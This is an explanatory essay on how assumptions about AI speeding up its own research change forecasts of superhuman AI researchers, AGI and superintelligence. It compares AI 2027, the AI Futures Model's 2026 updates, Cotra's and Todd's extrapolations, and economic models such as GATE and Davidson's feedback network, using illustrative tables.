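For the first gap, this gives 4 × 0.8 ÷ (5 × 1.61), or about five months. The next two gaps take about three and a half months and two months. The total of ten months is a little below the published figure, which comes from a simulation with wide ranges for every input.

The same formula shows what happens when only the speed-up changes:

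| Speed-up from AI | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in *AI 2027* | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| Half as large at every milestone | January 2028 | August 2028 | November 2028 |
| Fivefold throughout | January 2028 | 2031 | 2050 |
| None | 2031 | 2050 | 2145 |

Halving every speed-up delays ASI by only ten months. Holding the speed-up at five even as AI improves delays it by more than two decades. The forecast depends much more on whether the speed-up keeps growing than on its size at any one milestone.

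The last row is too pessimistic as a forecast, because companies will keep buying chips. At the growth rates in the first section's example, chips and software together raise effective compute about 2.4 times as fast as software alone. If the human-only times shrink in proportion, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2028 instead of 2031, without any help from AI. ASI would still be about 50 years away, and chip growth could hardly continue at that rate for so long.

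Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure about the size of the later gaps. Their 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human work. Their interval for the date of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even though they take the superhuman coder as given.

### Objections to the scenario

The initial fivefold speed-up is open to question. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, while waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next do not speed up much. By Amdahl's law, that makes research five times as fast only if coding used to take about 80% of the time. Kwa's colleagues at METR thought 50% was a reasonable figure, which would give a twofold speed-up. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect some of the speed-up to come from companies shifting resources more flexibly between projects, since chips would no longer have to work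 on one team's experiment while another team wrote its code.

Nathan Lambert considered the scenario well thought out but pointed in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* to a key assumption behind it, that very strong coding agents will mature into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had considered several ways this could happen:

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Years people alone would need |
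|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is already a top researcher | 15% | 0 |
| Training tasks that need no more compute than before | 25% | 2 |
| Training tasks that need much more compute | 30% | about 5 |
| A scientific advance, for example in learning without clear answers | 30% | about 5 |

The formula above implies that a five-year scientific problem would take only six months with AI's help. That calculation assumes AI speeds up the search for a new way to learn as much as it speeds up everything else. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly only where a program can check the answer would dispute this assumption. Outside forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median estimate of 0.55 years for this gap, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

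Other critics objected to the dates. One found the title *AI 2027* odd because the forecasters' medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The reply was that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year in each forecast. A median can be later than the most likely year because AI could be delayed for many years but can't arrive in the past. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

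In May 2025, Lifland revised AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the companion paper that predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, in response to feedback. The changes lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, by February 2026, the quantities the scenario predicted had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the stage from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. In July, they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put that stage between about August 2027 and October 2028.

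### The AI Futures Model

By then, the AI Futures Project had replaced its two separate forecasts with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The results raise effective compute, which brings better coders and better research taste, creating a feedback loop.

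Suppose AI makes coding almost instant, which lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If AI also learns three times as much from each experiment, research goes six times as fast. Further gains then have to come from better research taste or more chips, because coding already takes almost no time.

The December 2025 version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The AI Futures Project attributes a significant part of this delay to expecting smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. Other changes also contributed, so the share due to the feedback assumption is unknown.

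The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute full coding automation requires. This estimate originally relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. People also disagree about whether each doubling of task length takes less effective compute than the last, and different answers produce very different dates.

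Since August 2026, the group has preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. If programmers work three times as fast with AI, this number is two. If it then doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after six months and nine times as fast after a year. The extrapolation stops at the speed-up that full automation would bring. The new methods made the group's dates only slightly earlier, but METR's assessment of Anthropic changed them a great deal three months later.

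### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopt METR's assessment that AI is now making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the finding that progress up to July was slower than predicted, because that comparison covered many other predictions.

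They used the same model and range of assumptions, but kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo's August forecast had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. A larger speed-up today therefore brought the model's date forward by almost two years.

This large shift is partly a product of the method. The remaining futures were unlikely under the model, and some of their other assumptions are unusual too. In the median one, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because the speed-up then had to grow more slowly than in most of the remaining futures. They tried to find out why the model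 had given these futures such a low probability but reached no strong conclusion.

Their simpler methods give a rough date for the superhuman AI researcher if feedback grows no stronger. Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. That is only five to seven months later than February, and part of the difference comes from the higher level of taste in the full model. Two other methods also leave out the effect of further automation. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its tasks gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

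If the recent pace is real and continues, further feedback therefore makes little difference to when AI can take over AI research. It has more time to take effect between that point and AGI. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to AGI, before 2028. They all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027, so if AI reaches that higher level before 2028, at most a year would separate the two.

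Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this second step. In the model, AGI is another milestone of AI research, but many people who expect AGI to take longer think progress will depend on collecting data in other fields. METR studied only research inside an AI company, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but now also thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7, and Lifland and colleagues discarded the wrong futures.

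The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier, but not this far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow down.

### Naive extrapolations

Cotra needs only one line of arithmetic to reach an even more dramatic conclusion. In a passage that Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes, she reasons that about a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace to roughly doubling it. At the doubled pace, the next year's worth takes six months and doubles the pace again. The doubling after that takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks:

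6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

If software had no limits, progress would become infinite within a year. Cotra expects software to reach its limits first, but she thinks those limits are far away. On this reasoning, "extreme superintelligence" would arrive by about November 2027.

Cotra calls the calculation naive. It takes METR's estimate at face value and assumes that AI's effect grows smoothly, with every doubling of the pace requiring the same amount of progress. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, each doubling will require more progress than the last:

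| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace, relative to the last | Time until the next doubling | Time for the doubling after that | Time until progress becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (Cotra) | 6 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| 1.25 times as much | 7.5 months | 4.7 months | 1.7 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.8 months | 3 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | never |

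The starting figure matters just as much. METR's estimate is an average over the whole year since October 2025, so that year may contain almost two years of progress at the old pace. In that case, every doubling would take nearly twice as long, and Cotra's total would be closer to two years. Häggström takes her to mean that the naive answer still deserves attention because it is unclear whether a more realistic model would give an earlier or later date.

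Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. According to Häggström, Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence at about one in three within a year and above one half within three years.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from how much of its research Anthropic says it has automated. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection is naive in a different way from Cotra's calculation, because it assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the trend implies and relies on one company's ratings of its own work. But it does not depend on any feedback beyond what is already in the trend.

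Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, cites another of Todd's trend extrapolations, in which the doubling is a one-time jump and AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029. That is a higher bar than AGI, so on this view AGI could arrive within about three years even if the feedback loop never strengthens. The extrapolation depends on current trends carrying over to work that benchmarks measure badly.

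Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed mostly because he came to accept the argument about feedback. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His reason is that automated research would compress a great deal of progress into one year. He had also seen new evidence, including METR's assessment and AI's results in mathematics, so the feedback assumption doesn't explain the whole change.

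### What forecasters expected before METR's assessment

Experts and professional forecasters thought a large acceleration was much less likely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it an 8% chance.

These answers predate METR's assessment. A doubling at one company three years before the deadline makes them look low, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were already threefold. The forecasters' recent record also suggests that their answers are low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it,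 but by less. However, forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves could still be right that its improvement will not keep accelerating.

### Dates with and without the feedback

The forecasts in the table predict different things, so dates can be compared only within a row. "No source" means nobody has published a figure for that case. The dates for *AI 2027* without feedback come from the calculation above and assume that the stock of chips never grows.

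| Forecast | Feedback assumed | Date with it | Date without it or with it weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025: ASI | Software research 5 times as fast, rising to 2,000 times | April 2028 | 2050 if it stays at 5 times; 2145 with no help from AI |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025: full automation of coding | Large speed-ups before coding is fully automated | As in the model behind *AI 2027* | About 3–5 years later, partly because of other changes |
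| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: superhuman AI researcher | Overall progress 1.7 times as fast now, and accelerating | February 2027 | July or September 2027 with no further acceleration |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No source |
| Cotra, November 2026: extreme superintelligence | The pace doubles after six months, then three, and so on | By about November 2027 | No source |
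| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz: near-full automation of Anthropic's research | None beyond the current trend | No source | End of 2027 |
| Todd, cited by Linch: AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field | A single doubling of the pace | No source | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |
| Patel, November 2026: AI as good as the best experts in every field | Automated research compresses a great deal of progress into a year | By 2030, possibly 2027 | At least "the better part of a decade" away, in his earlier view |

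## How the assumption moves the dates in economic models

Most of the forecasts in the previous section cover AI companies in isolation. Economic models add a second feedback loop that runs through the rest of the economy. AI that can do more kinds of work raises output, and some of the extra output pays for chips and research, which make AI more capable. In such models, automated research is only one source of acceleration, and how much sooner it brings AGI depends on how strong the others are.

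### From the first automated tasks to the last

Tom Davidson built one of the first formal models of this process in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the foundations of the economics of self-improving AI. Davidson assumes that AI trained with more effective compute can do more complex tasks, so automation spreads gradually in his model.

The model's "FLOP gap" (a FLOP is a single calculation) describes how gradually AI automates tasks. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), which borrows the idea, defines it as the gap between the effective compute at which AI begins to affect the economy significantly and the amount at which it can do essentially every task. At the growth rates from the first section, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.5 years if AI does nothing to speed up research.

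In reality, AI would speed up research before full automation. Suppose that AI takes over an equal share of software research tasks with each doubling of effective compute, and supplies 1,000 times as much labour as people did on each task it takes over. If σ between tasks is 1, so that extra work on one task can partly make up for less on another, research effort rises by a factor of 1,000^*f*, where *f* is the share of tasks AI does. If extra work on one task can't make up for less on another, the slow human tasks set the pace, as in Amdahl's law. The table gives the years from the first significant effects to full automation, using a simplified version of this kind of model with invented figures, not Davidson's results.

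| How AI speeds up software research | 100-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Human tasks hold up the rest | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| σ = 1, with researchers partly duplicating each other's work (λ = 0.5) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| σ = 1, with no duplication (λ = 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

If the gap were 10,000-fold and AI began to cross it at the end of 2026, full automation would come in mid-2030 without any feedback and in the autumn of 2027 with the strongest feedback in the table. The calculation leaves out ideas getting harder to find, which would lengthen the times in every row but the first. It also holds the growth of training compute constant, whereas an integrated model lets that growth respond to the economy.

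### GATE

*GATE* explicitly links AI development to the economy in three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates how much the economy produces and can reinvest. An imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on AI, and on what, to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

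Despite this detail, GATE has no separate human or AI researchers. It uses the same kind of equation as Chan and colleagues but replaces research labour with money:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and I is spending on software research. AI speeds up research by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more. If AI researchers became ten times cheaper, a dollar would buy more research, but the constant c would stay the same unless the user changed it.

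Epoch AI's justification is that spending becomes a better measure of research as AI replaces human labour. Users who think people will remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ. In the first section's example, suppose spending on software research rises tenfold today and ideas get no harder to find. If λ is 1, research goes ten times as fast and AGI is 1.1 years away. If λ is 0.6, research goes four times as fast and AGI is 2.4 years away. If λ is 0.3, research goes twice as fast and AGI is 3.7 years away. The choice of λ therefore largely takes the place of the explicit assumption about automated research in other models.

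GATE also limits how far software can improve. When software is halfway to its ceiling, measured in doublings, the same research produces half the growth. Better chip designs improve only new chips, whereas better software improves every chip in use.

AI can also do harder tasks if it spends more computing power on each one. In an example from the paper, a model that can use up to 100 times the usual computing power while working is as capable as one trained with ten times the compute. At the first section's growth rates, that equals almost 11 months of progress. The gain is limited because most such techniques can replace only a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute.

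In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that GATE produces rapid growth more easily than they had expected and supports much larger investments in AI than companies were making. They contrast this with economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output in ten years. Others think AI could raise world growth above 30% a year.

More investment brings AGI closer even if AI does no research. But GATE's planner probably invests earlier than real companies would, because it counts benefits that would go to others and, in the basic version, knows in advance how much compute is needed for automation. Optional settings relax both assumptions.

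### A network of feedback loops

By contrast, Davidson and colleagues include AI researchers in their 2026 model. They treat the economy as a network in which progress in one kind of research also helps the others. For example, better chips run more AI workers, which can then improve both software and chips.

Suppose AI does all software research, where the returns to research (r) are 0.8, and a tenth of chip research, where they are 5. If σ between human and AI tasks is 1, a tenth of the work contributes a tenth of the returns, which makes the chip loop's strength 0.5. Neither loop would sustain itself alone. But doubling either software efficiency or chip performance doubles the amount of AI labour, and that labour improves both:

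| Further doublings produced | By one doubling of software efficiency | By one doubling of chip performance |
|---|---|---|
| In software efficiency | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| In chip performance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One doubling of software therefore produces 0.8 doublings of software and 0.5 of chip performance, which together add 1.3 doublings of AI labour. Those 1.3 doublings then produce 1.04 doublings of software and 0.65 of chip performance, or 1.69 in total. Each round is 1.3 times as large as the last, so progress accelerates.

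Mathematicians call this factor of 1.3 the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In a larger network, the largest eigenvalue is the factor by which gains grow each round once their mix across sectors settles. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is that this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

The wider economy adds another loop because higher output pays for more chips. In a simple version, if AI does 5% of the work of producing goods and services, doubling AI labour eventually produces about 0.05 doublings of output and therefore of the number of chips. With the same invented returns, the network's strength is then:

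| Share of software research AI does | Share of chip research | Share of other production | Strength of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 1.30 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.70 |

A small amount of automation elsewhere can thus make up for a software loop that is slightly too weak. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues of their work for a general audience, gives a threshold based on past data. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating chip research has several times as much effect as automating the production of goods, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other research.

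Growth rises slowly at first and then very quickly as automation approaches the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% removes any limit on it.

Even above the threshold, acceleration can take many years. In the example with a strength of 1.3, suppose the number of chips is fixed, software efficiency initially triples each year, and chip performance initially grows 1.35-fold a year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75 for software, and λ = 1 and β = 0.2 for chips, the combined pace takes about 16 years to rise tenfold. In the first section's example, AGI would arrive long before then. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that growth just above the threshold may take many decades to become infinite. Their six-year simulation assumes full automation of software research, and this assumption shortens the wait most.

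The 13% figure also depends on σ between tasks being 1. If AI does 13% of the work and σ is 1, every doubling of AI labour raises output by about 9%. If σ is 0.5, the first doubling raises output by 7%, but once AI labour has grown 100-fold, another doubling adds less than 0.1%, because the tasks that only people can do limit output. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation matters as much as the share automated so far.

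### What "explosive" growth means for a date

The date when a model's growth becomes infinite is easy to mistake for a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and on that day there were about 8.3 billion people. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which recalls this episode, points out that the standard equation for an intelligence explosion gives one exact date without any measure of its uncertainty.

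Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. In the standard equation, accelerating growth always becomes infinite at a definite time. But if ability A improves at a rate proportional to A × log(A), its growth rate rises exponentially, so A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite. Ord also gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If that pattern continued, the system would keep accelerating but never reach infinity.

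This distinction may hardly affect the date of AGI. In the table, each kind of growth starts at the first section's pace of 13.5-fold a year. AGI again requires a millionfold gain, and the next column shows how long a further millionfold gain takes.

| How the growth rate changes | Years until AGI | Years until a further millionfold gain | Years until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5.3 | 10.6 | never |
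| It rises each year by 60% of its starting value | 2.9 | 4.5 | never |
| It rises by 50% a year | 2.8 | 4.1 | never |
| It rises by 7% with each doubling of effective compute | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AGI dates in the three accelerating cases are within weeks of each other, and the cases differ mainly in what happens afterwards. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish which kind of growth is under way. Small errors near a threshold can reverse a prediction about the distant future, and measurements of AI's abilities are noisy.

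A measure can also become infinite without AI becoming generally intelligent. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, would be infinite if AI never failed at the kind of tasks METR tests. That AI could still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas. Progress may also stall before AGI if it reaches one of the limits Ord mentions, which are those of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the system that starts the process.

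### Broad automation of the economy

Some economists expect AI to change the world mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes a version of this case. An economy can't quickly add human workers, but if its workers are AI systems, it can build more of them and reinvest what they produce. The paper considers nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

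This claim is about what happens once AI can do most work, so it doesn't give a date for AGI. The paper leaves open how quickly AI could take over that work.

To compare the two routes, suppose that from today companies can't devote a larger share of the economy to AI. Training compute then grows only as fast as output and better chips allow. With computing power per dollar rising 1.35-fold a year, the first section's example gives these waits for AGI, in years:

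| Pace of software research | Output grows 3% a year | Output grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Three times as fast | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Economic growth of 30% a year brings AGI only 1.4 years closer, while a threefold speed-up of software research brings it almost six years closer. Growth has a smaller effect because it takes time to compound, and even the 1.4-year figure rests on the generous assumption that output grows at 30% from the start.

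Someone who expects broad automation to matter more would question whether software research could triple its speed on its own. If better AI depends on data and experience from workplaces, as Reed argues, automated researchers would have to wait for other companies to adopt AI. On the table's assumptions, the top row would then apply and AGI would arrive in 2035 or 2036. If adoption were too slow to maintain even the present pace of software progress, AGI would arrive later.

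The routes can also reinforce each other. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, economic growth pays for data collection as well as chips, so revenue from AI used at work could relieve a data shortage that automated research could not. A company that can't improve its models much through research inside a data centre would then depend on broad automation to restart the software loop.

### Which assumptions have measurements behind them

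The assumptions that most affect the date are among the least well measured. The table uses the example from the first section, except in the row on economic growth, which uses the slower growth of computing power just described.

| Assumption | Range | Years until AGI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in effective compute needed for AGI | A thousandfold to a billionfold | 2.7 to 8.0 | None that is direct |
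| Speed-up of software research, starting today | None to tenfold | 5.3 to 1.1 | Estimates for one company, partly secret |
| σ between research labour and experiment compute, with 100 times the labour | 0.5 to 2 | 3.7 to 0.4 | Two estimates that conflict |
| Economic growth, if AI's share of spending stops rising | 3% to 30% a year | 9.7 to 8.3 | Good for the past, none for an economy run by AI |
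| Improvement in computing power per dollar | Present rate to twice that rate | 5.3 to 4.8 | Good for the past |

Davidson and colleagues say that researchers can observe every quantity in their condition: labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks AI has automated. National accounts record labour's share of income, but the returns to software research are much less certain, since published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The share of tasks automated depends on how one divides work into tasks.

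Their condition also takes the value of σ between tasks as given. An economist could measure all three quantities perfectly and still be wrong about whether growth will explode, because that depends on how badly the economy will need the work that AI can't yet do.
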